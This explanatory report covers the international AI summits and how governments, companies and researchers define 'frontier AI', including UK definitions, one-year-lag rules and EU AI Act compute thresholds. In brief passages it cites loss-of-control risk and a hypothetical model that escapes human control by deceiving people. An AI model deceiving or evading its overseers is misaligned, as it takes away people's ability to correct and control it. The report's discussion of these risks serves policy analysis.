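# How frontier AI is defined in governance, and why AI summits have focused on frontier risk

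## The AI summits and the terms used at them

The AI summits are international meetings on artificial intelligence that governments have convened since November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park. Ministers, company executives, researchers and some civil society groups attend. The British hosts called their meeting the AI Safety Summit, but "AI safety" can cover many systems and harms, from hiring software that unfairly rejects applicants to a chatbot that helps someone build a weapon. A host therefore has to choose which AI and which harms the meeting will address, and that choice strongly affects who is invited.

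In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction published before the event, the UK government acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition. It defined the term very broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms as well as physical ones. The summit, however, would focus mainly on two dangers from "frontier AI", roughly the most capable general-purpose models at the time. One was misuse, such as a biological or cyber attack by someone whom a model had helped. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and existing international bodies, which it said were better placed to handle them.

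The summit's focus on frontier AI affected who was invited. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who represented the prime minister in planning the summit, wrote that about 100 people would attend and that this meant "making very tough decisions about invitations", as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Many start-ups and investors wanted to come. Clifford kept the corporate places for companies "building the most powerful models", and said the aim was to scrutinise those companies and not to "pull up the drawbridge" behind them. This was a reasonable way to allocate limited places if the worst dangers lie at the frontier. But a group with good evidence about biased software in policing had a weaker claim to a place, because the hosts had put its subject outside the main agenda.

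### The summit series

| Date | Official name | Host | Approximate attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | 100 |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and the United Kingdom (Seoul and online) | 50 governments and organisations listed |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France (Paris) | More than 1,000 |
| 16–20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | India (New Delhi) | 600,000 recorded |
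| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland (Geneva), with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair | Still to come |
| 2028 | Still to come | United Arab Emirates | Still to come |

The attendance figures measure different things. The figure of 100 for Bletchley Park was a planning limit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees has 120 governments and organisations, so the headcount was probably somewhat higher than 100. The only figure for Seoul comes from the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list of participants, which has 50 entries. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "mini summit" with lower attendance than Bletchley Park. The national leaders met by video. France wanted a large event, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris.

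The New Delhi attendance figure is the hardest to compare with the rest. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants, but this was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation. The figure reflects public interest in the event rather than how many people took part in the official discussions. The paper also relays complaints that the organisers kept civil society out of the main discussions.

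Participants at Bletchley Park had planned to meet every six months. The Seoul summit kept to that schedule, but the intervals have since grown to nine, twelve and then sixteen months. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's communications office, BAKOM, gives the theme of the next summit as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The United Arab Emirates will co-chair that summit and host its own in 2028, according to SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition* (2026).

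The key word in the summits' official names changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact", though Seoul's name used none of the three. Only the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits centred on frontier risk, and Seoul did so less clearly because its hosts put innovation and inclusivity beside safety on the agenda. Still, the UK government said in *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* that discussions would focus on safety and the potential capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the closing announcement, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies would set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and governments would work together to set the thresholds at which risks become severe.

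The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* page lists five themes for the 2025 Paris summit: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Frontier risk could come up under trust or governance, but the programme was no longer organised around it. The 2026 New Delhi summit continued this shift, as hosts gave more attention to investment and to the interests of countries without a leading AI developer. The description of the summits as meetings about frontier risk therefore fits only those held in 2023 and 2024.

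### Models, systems and compute

Arguments over the scope of these meetings use a handful of technical terms, and several of the terms overlap.

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a prediction or a passage of text. Most current models learn to do this from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. An AI *system* is one or more models together with the other parts that make them usable, such as a chat window, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley Park meeting, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT, the product that people open in a browser, as an example of a system.

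This matters for rule-making because rules can apply to the company that trains the model or to the company that puts it into a product. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training establishes a model's capabilities and that every system built on the model inherits them. No single application shows all of these capabilities, so an inspector who examines a homework helper may learn very little about whether the underlying model could also write malicious code.

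*Narrow AI* does one task or a few very similar ones. A chess program, the standard example, may beat every human player and still be unable to sort photos, because what it has learned about chess does not automatically carry over to other tasks. Search engines also use narrow AI to rank results. The UK government did not entirely exclude narrow systems from the Bletchley Park summit. It accepted that a few very specific ones might have dangerous capabilities, and that nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be.

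*General-purpose AI* can perform many different tasks. The same chatbot can summarise a lease, translate a letter and write a short program. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made "general-purpose AI model" a legal category, and Schwab and colleagues trace the term's use as a regulatory concept to that law. The term's boundary is less clear for specialised models. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, although people outside biology might reasonably call a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules narrow. Their reason is that scientists can adapt models of this kind to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact.

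A *foundation model* is a model that developers train on broad data at large scale so that they or others can adapt it to many uses. The UK government took this definition from a Stanford research centre. One company might train such a model further on medical scans, while another uses it to run a customer service chatbot. The terms "foundation model" and "general-purpose model" mostly refer to the same models, but the first emphasizes what people build on them and the second emphasizes the range of things they can do. In British usage, frontier models are the few most capable general-purpose models.

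It is hard to measure whether a model is at the top, so lawmakers have often relied on a stand-in, *training compute*, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A machine doing a trillion calculations a second would need about three million years to reach it. FLOP measures an amount of work and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures speed.

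Developers finish training in weeks or months because they run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. This cost helps explain why so few companies could meet Clifford's test for an invitation.

### Civil society and industry

Civil society here means organisations and groups outside government and business. It includes charities, trade unions, human rights groups, independent research institutes, and panels of citizens who meet to hear evidence and make recommendations. Summit organisers usually list these groups together with universities, which makes it hard to see at a glance who was represented.

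Stephanie Hare wrote in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert comments from the London defence think tank RUSI, that civil society was "noticeably absent" from the guest list for the Bletchley Park summit. Hare meant labour unions, civil liberties and children's rights organisations, and environmental groups. The government's published list has 46 entries under "academia and civil society", but most are universities, learned academies and policy institutes. "Absent" was too strong, because the list includes a few groups that work on rights and discrimination, among them the Algorithmic Justice League. Hare was right about unions, since none are listed. More than 100 civil society organisations and unions signed an open letter that called the event "a missed opportunity", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*.

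The combined share for academia and civil society then fell from 46 of 120 entries (38%) at Bletchley Park to 9 of 50 (18%) in Seoul. The entries count organisations, not people. Seoul was a smaller event, but the companies' share rose slightly, from 40 entries (33%) to 18 (36%).

Industry bodies differ from civil society organisations because they represent companies, even when they are non-profits. Examples include techUK, the British technology trade association, and the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 "industry and related organisations" at Bletchley Park, and the other six included trade bodies such as techUK. The distinction matters in practice because techUK was also one of the four organisations that the UK government partnered with on official events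 before the summit to bring in a wider range of voices.

Some organisations could be classed as either industry or civil society. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi that develops its own AI models, appears under academia and civil society for Bletchley Park and among the companies for Seoul. Cohere for AI, the research arm of the company Cohere, appeared under civil society, while Cohere itself appeared under industry. A count of "civil society participants" at any summit depends on how such organisations are classified, which hosts rarely explain.

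### Declarations and laws

Governments at a summit usually sign a joint text. Leaders of 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministers' statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed in Paris. A note at the head of the Paris text, which Digital Watch reproduces in *AI Action Summit* (2025), restricts it to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. The summits have therefore excluded military AI from the start, though many people would rank it among the main dangers.

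None of these declarations is legally binding. They set out what the signatories agree on and intend to do, and a government that goes back on one may face criticism but no legal penalty. The promises that companies made in Seoul about when they would hold back a model are not legally binding either. The texts still have some value. The United Kingdom and the United States announced government institutes for AI safety around the Bletchley Park meeting, and in Seoul ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to have such institutes work together as a network.

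The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and further duties on those whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, places similar duties on developers of frontier models. These duties apply whether or not a company has attended a summit. Definitions matter much more in these laws than in a summit declaration, where diplomats can leave "frontier AI" vague with little consequence, because a developer needs to know whether the law covers its model.

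Binding rules of this kind are still uncommon. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management for advanced AI remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make parts of it legal requirements. Schwab and colleagues mapped the provisions of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one and excluding the United States and China. They found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none of the twenty legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The definitions were mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where a badly drafted definition has the least effect.

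## Frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models

An early definition of frontier AI was based on danger, although the word "frontier" suggests a comparison with other models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used the term for "highly capable foundation models" that "could possess dangerous capabilities". The danger had to be severe, such as serious physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale. The paper's examples include a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon and one that escapes human control by deceiving people. It came out in July, four months before the Bletchley Park summit, and its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

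The definition includes the word "could" because Anderljung and colleagues wanted some rules to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous, so a good reason for suspicion was enough. They did not think the models then in public use met even this standard, so GPT-4, the leading model of the time, was not a frontier model in their sense. However, they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might meet it.

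The authors acknowledged that under this approach, a regulator would have to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules applied, even though one of the main purposes of the rules was to make developers assess danger. Some of them preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, whether or not anyone suspects danger. In an appendix, they described a compromise. The regulator would find the most capable general model that testers had shown to be safe, and the rules would cover only models likely to surpass it. This threshold would rise as regulators learned more. But it is hard to predict whether one model will surpass another, because a developer with less computing power can still do better with a new algorithm or better data. The authors recommended none of these options, and they acknowledged that their own definition was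 too imprecise for a regulator to use.

### From danger to relative capability

Later in July 2023, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic set up the Frontier Model Forum. In the joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they defined frontier models without reference to danger, as large-scale models that can do many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this covers only a model more capable than every existing one. The founders cannot have meant it that strictly, since they required members to develop and deploy frontier models and presumably counted their own current products.

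Three months later, the UK government used a very similar definition for the Bletchley Park summit. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government wrote that it had built on definitions already used by companies and civil society groups. It did not say which ones, but the Forum's was probably among them. Adding "match" solved the problem with the Forum's definition, because existing models could now count as frontier models.

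If frontier AI is defined only by relative capability, at least one model always qualifies, and that model might be harmless. The evidence is also easier to obtain, because an official can compare scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, without having to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A model leaves the category only when other models overtake it, whereas Anderljung and colleagues thought that a model might stop being frontier AI because society had improved its defences.

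The change also affects what it means to call frontier AI dangerous. If frontier AI is defined as AI that could do severe harm, calling it dangerous adds almost nothing. Under the British definition, the claim that it is dangerous is factual and could be wrong, so the people who make it have to supply evidence. That is an advantage, but the definition can also exclude a dangerous model.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Both kinds must match or exceed today's most advanced models, but only narrow systems must also be potentially harmful to count. A tool that only designs proteins cannot match a chatbot across a wide variety of tasks, so the signatories presumably meant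 that a narrow system should equal the best at its own task. Three months later, in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government separated "highly capable general-purpose AI" from "highly capable narrow AI". It gave biology as an example of a field for narrow AI and expected such models to outperform humans within their field.

Companies changed the wording again in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 organisations that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments defined frontier AI as general-purpose "models or systems" that match or exceed "the most advanced models" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They had dropped "today's" and added systems. The commitments applied only to frontier AI. The signatories included IBM, Naver and Samsung Electronics, whose models few people at the time would have ranked level with the best from OpenAI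 or Google. On a strict reading, a company with no models at the frontier had promised very little.

### Definitions that allow a year's lag

If a frontier model has to match the very best, only one or two developers may qualify at any time. The Frontier Model Forum has since widened its definition. Its *Our mission* page now describes a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". In December 2026, for example, a general-purpose model would qualify if it outperformed every other model that was in wide use by December 2025. Because the comparison is only with "other" models, last year's leader still qualifies until a better model has been in wide use for a year.

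The Forum uses this definition for membership, and says it is not limited to state-of-the-art models so that it can include more organisations that can contribute to the Forum's work. That reason is sensible for a membership rule but has little to do with risk, so a legislator who borrowed the definition would need a different justification.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts two kinds of evidence that a model qualifies as frontier AI, ordinary benchmarks and "high-risk capability assessments". In a technical report, the Forum describes one such assessment, in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, with and without access to a model, and assessors measure how much the model raises their success rate. Dangerous capabilities are therefore one way to show that a model is ahead, but a model without them can still qualify on ordinary benchmarks.

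In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed that independent auditors examine leading AI companies. To specify which companies, they defined frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system that is at most a year behind the best on a wide range of general benchmarks. Miles Brundage and Markus Anderljung co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 one, so they have worked with both approaches. Brundage and colleagues focused on the most capable systems because people understand new systems least. They preferred to measure capability directly because it is more closely related to risk than spending or computing power, but they accepted that regulators find such inputs easier to use.

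These two one-year rules will usually give the same answer. But the Forum compares candidates only with models in wide use, so an unreleased model does not raise its standard, however good it is. Brundage and colleagues did not limit the state of the art in this way, and they also included whole systems.

| Definition | Measure | Compared with | Lag allowed | Models or systems | Danger required |
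|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Potential for severely dangerous capabilities | No other model | Not applicable | Models | Yes, as a possibility |
| Frontier Model Forum at launch, July 2023 | Capability across many tasks | Most advanced existing models | None; must be better | Models | No |
| UK government, October 2023 | Capability across many tasks | "Today's" most advanced models | None | Models | No |
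| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | General or narrow capability | "Today's" most advanced models | None | Models, and some narrow AI | For narrow AI only |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Capability across many tasks | The most advanced models | None | Both | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, current | Benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments | Models in wide use for at least 12 months | About a year | Models | No |
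| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | Broad set of general benchmarks | State of the art | One year | Both | No |

### The two readings of "today's"

Every definition in the table except that of Anderljung and colleagues compares a model with the best ones on some date. The UK government did not make clear which date it meant. "Today's most advanced models" could mean those of October 2023, when the government published the definition, or those that are most advanced when someone applies it.

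On the fixed reading, the standard stays where it was in 2023. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) as its main examples. Any model that has reached their level since then would permanently count as frontier AI. By late 2026 the category would include many models that nobody would call advanced, and a summit on frontier AI would no longer have a narrow subject.

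If "frontier" means the most capable models at any given time, the standard rises whenever a developer releases a more capable one, so the category stays small. But older models drop out of it without having changed. If a model could help someone plan a cyber attack in 2023, it can give the same help in 2026, although defenders may be better prepared.

The evidence favours reading the frontier as moving rather than fixed. The discussion paper introduced its examples with the word "Today", and *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a British government foresight paper, described the category "As of October 2023" as mainly foundation models built on very large neural networks. Neither qualification would have been necessary if the category were permanent. The government also promised to work out where the frontier was and where it might advance, and in 2024 it proposed "dynamic thresholds" for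 any future law. The main evidence for a fixed frontier is the word "exceed", because a model can exceed the most advanced one only at the moment it takes the lead. The drafters were probably thinking about the models due in the following months, and may not have considered how the sentence would read three years later.

Which reading is better depends on why one singles these models out. If the worry is that nobody yet knows what new models can do, the standard should move, because researchers have had three years to study the models of 2023. If the worry is a particular ability, such as giving useful help with a weapon, a fixed standard makes more sense, set at the level where that ability appears. Anderljung and colleagues thought the models of 2023 fell short of that level.

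The thresholds set by the one-year rules also move, but the capability gap they allow depends on how fast AI is progressing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index of general capability grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. When progress is this fast, a model can be much weaker than the best and still be less than a year behind. Brundage and colleagues also warned that if progress slowed sharply, last year's best model would be almost as good as this year's, so very few systems would be good enough to count as frontier.

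### Four test cases

The definitions give different answers on hard cases, as the table below shows for December 2026.

| Definition | Leading model of 2023 | Open-weight model eight months behind | Narrow biological design tool | Ordinary model with tools and extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Probably not | If it could be severely dangerous | No | If it could be severely dangerous |
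| UK government, fixed reading | Yes | Yes | No | Probably, even without the tools |
| UK government, moving reading | No | No | No | No, if one judges the model alone |
| Bletchley Declaration | Same as UK government | Same as UK government | If it could cause harm and is among the best | Same as UK government |
| Seoul commitments | Probably not | Probably not | No | If the whole system matches the best |
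| Frontier Model Forum | No | Yes | No | Depends on how testers run it |
| Brundage and colleagues | No | Yes | No | If the system is within a year of the best |

Most of the definitions do not say who makes these decisions. The Forum, which is governed by a board of representatives from its member companies, can apply its own rule to applicants. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until 2025) tests advanced models, but the UK government said in 2024 that the Institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe.

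GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, is now far more than a year behind the frontier. In 2023 the UK government said that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, a "50% horizon" of about 12 hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours.

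An exact comparison between the two generations would be difficult, because tests that were hard in 2023 are often too easy to be informative now. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, treats 2022 to 2024 as a separate era in its comparison of models and identifies four benchmarks that helped define the state of the art then. Epoch AI's index is one way around the problem. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, the index uses a statistical technique to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is from the available results, placing both on one scale. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both.

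The gap for GPT-4 is so wide that anyone with published results could rule it out under a one-year rule without a precise figure. Under the fixed reading, GPT-4 counts as frontier AI because it matches itself. A regulator who followed Anderljung and colleagues would have more work to do, because they recommended repeating a risk assessment when new techniques for enhancing a released model appear. The regulator would have to test the 2023 model with the tools of 2026.

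**An open-weight model eight months behind the best.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Estimates of how far such models trail the leaders vary considerably:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had achieved earlier. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days.
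- Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index.
- Mozilla gets about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared cyber capabilities, and the best open-weight model there was GLM-5.3.
- The analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

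The private benchmarks may give the better estimate, because public questions can end up in a model's training data. All of these estimates are below 12 months, so the model counts as frontier under both one-year rules. A six-month rule would be much harder to apply, because the answer would depend on which test is used. The model does not qualify under the moving reading of the UK definition, because it does not match the best models.

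Another advantage of measuring the gap in months is that it requires only a ranking of models and their release dates. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Saying that one model is 10% less capable than another therefore has no exact meaning. Measuring in months avoids only part of this problem, because the ranking still depends on the benchmarks.

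An independent tester could measure how far an open-weight model lags behind the frontier without the developer's help. Its danger is harder to assess, because anyone could download the model and train it further. Anderljung and colleagues counted a foundation model as frontier AI if further training could make it severely dangerous, even in one narrow field, so a regulator would have to test modified versions as well. Brundage and colleagues include open-weight models in their definition, but they designed their audits mainly for closed models, which outsiders have trouble accessing.

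Almost every definition of frontier AI excludes a model that designs proteins or genetic sequences better than any other system but can do nothing else, even though it could be more dangerous than most chatbots. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left out narrow models. They cited an experiment in which researchers had a drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They thought more targeted rules should cover systems whose harms are intended or easy to foresee, and that any gaps in existing law needed urgent attention. The UK government similarly thought in 2024 that narrow systems were more likely to have an existing regulator. Brundage and colleagues also left such tools out of their definition, but suggested that auditors might cover them through a separate threshold for specific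 risks.

The Bletchley Declaration is the exception, although it does not specify how harmful a narrow system must be to count as "relevant". It is also unclear which biological models are narrow. The UK government's discussion paper excluded AlphaFold as narrow AI, while Bengio and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose. Even if they are right, such a model would do very badly on a broad set of general benchmarks and so would fail a one-year rule. Specialists in biology and biosecurity are best placed to judge it, and they would have to measure what users can do with the tool that they could not do without it. The Forum's test with novices may not suit these tools, because some are useful only to trained scientists.

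A company can improve a model that is well behind the best by giving it a web browser, letting it use much more computing power on each answer, or adding a scaffold, which is software that prompts the model to plan a task and carry it out step by step. The UK government pointed out in 2023 that better tools and scaffolds cost little compared with training, so many people could make these improvements once they had access to a model. A threshold based on training compute would miss them, because they come after training.

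Definitions that cover only models don't make clear whether an ordinary model counts as frontier if it outperforms last year's best models when run with a scaffold. The Forum does not specify whether to test models with or without scaffolds. Published rankings already mix results for models alone with results for larger systems. For example, in Mozilla's comparison of leading models, the scores for two closed models, Fable 5 and Sol, are for deployed systems with fallbacks.

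The Seoul commitments and the definition from Brundage and colleagues cover the whole system, which raises the question of who is responsible for it. Brundage and colleagues treat a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, for example by adding tool use, even if it did not train the model. A company that only builds someone else's model into a product does not count as one under their definition. An auditor would have to decide when an extension is significant, probably by testing the model with and without the additions. The auditor would also have to set how much computing power each system may use, since a weaker model can outscore a better one if it is given much more computing power.

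## Legal definitions in the European Union and the United States

The EU AI Act has no category called "frontier AI". Its upper category, general-purpose models with systemic risk, resembles the British definition of frontier AI because it depends on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. American lawmakers use the word "frontier" and define it mainly by training compute.

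### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The Act treats a model as general-purpose if it shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. "Significant generality" has no unit of measurement, so the developer of a small language model could not tell from the Act alone whether the rules applied. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a numerical test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can either generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

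The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines describes this as the usual amount for a model with one billion parameters and a large training dataset. A model of that size can run on an ordinary laptop. The Act's lower tier therefore covers models far smaller than any that the delegates at Bletchley Park would have called frontier AI.

The number is only a guide, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. One of their examples, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, is a model that transcribes speech. It produces text and may have taken more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, but it is not general-purpose because it does only one narrow task. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it does many different tasks well. AlphaFold 3, which Bengio and colleagues count as general-purpose, predicts molecular structures and so would not meet the numerical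 test however much compute its developer used. Its status would depend on a judgement of how general it is.

The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that reads the Act differently should expect a dispute.

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the provider is located, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act (2026) shows. Offering a model through an online interface or building it into an app counts as putting it on the market. Internal use can also count if the company needs the model to provide a service to others or if the use affects people's rights.

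### Systemic risk and the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the provider may argue that it does not.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to notify before the run is finished. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider. If the Commission rejects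 it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so filing a weak case does not delay them.

This argument should get easier to make as a model ages. The threshold stays at 10<sup>25</sup> until the Commission changes it, which the Act requires when technological developments make that necessary. Meanwhile, the most advanced models keep improving, so a model from 2024 can be well above the threshold but far less capable than the best models of 2026. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reported that around 20 models appeared to be above the threshold at the end of 2024, already a large number for a category based on matching the most advanced models.

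The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its advisory panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the evidence to consider, including benchmark results, the number of parameters and the number of business users. A small model that performs as well as the largest ones could therefore enter the upper tier. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so this power doesn't cover a tool that only designs proteins, however dangerous it is.

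### A worked example

An outsider can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word in the training data. Two of the six process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

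6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

| Threshold | FLOP | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10<sup>23</sup> | About 380 times the threshold |
| EU presumption of high-impact capabilities | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.8 times the threshold |
| Executive Order 14110, SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | 38% of the threshold |

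EU law therefore presumes that this model belongs in its upper tier, while California and New York law does not class it as a frontier model. The rule of six is approximate, but the estimate would have to be at least 2.6 times too low to change the American result, or 3.8 times too high to change the European one. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation for those models should count only the parameters used.

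Because Llama is open-weight, other companies can train it further. The Commission treats such a company as a provider only if it uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, one-third is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. A hospital that trained the model on another billion tokens of medical text would use roughly one five-thousandth of the compute needed to become a provider. A company that does become a provider this way has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

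Brundage and colleagues hold that giving a model tools can be enough to make a company a frontier developer. Under the Commission's rule, however, a company could add tools indefinitely without becoming the model's provider, because adding tools takes no training compute.

### Duties and enforcement in the EU

The Act's duties depend on the model's tier and, in the lower tier, on whether the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence.

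| Duty | General-purpose model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
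| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a provider must publish the weights and details of the model's architecture, and must let people use, change and share the model without charge. The exemptions do not cover models in the upper tier, so Llama 3.1 405B would not qualify under any licence unless Meta persuaded the Commission that the model carries no systemic risk. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission has approved or by explaining why another method is adequate.

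These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

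In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The regulation did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe. The EU therefore delayed rules on everyday uses of AI, which critics of the Bletchley Park agenda had wanted governments to put first, but not the rules for the most capable models.

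On 24 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society organisations complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The organisations want the EU to be able to check claims about compute.

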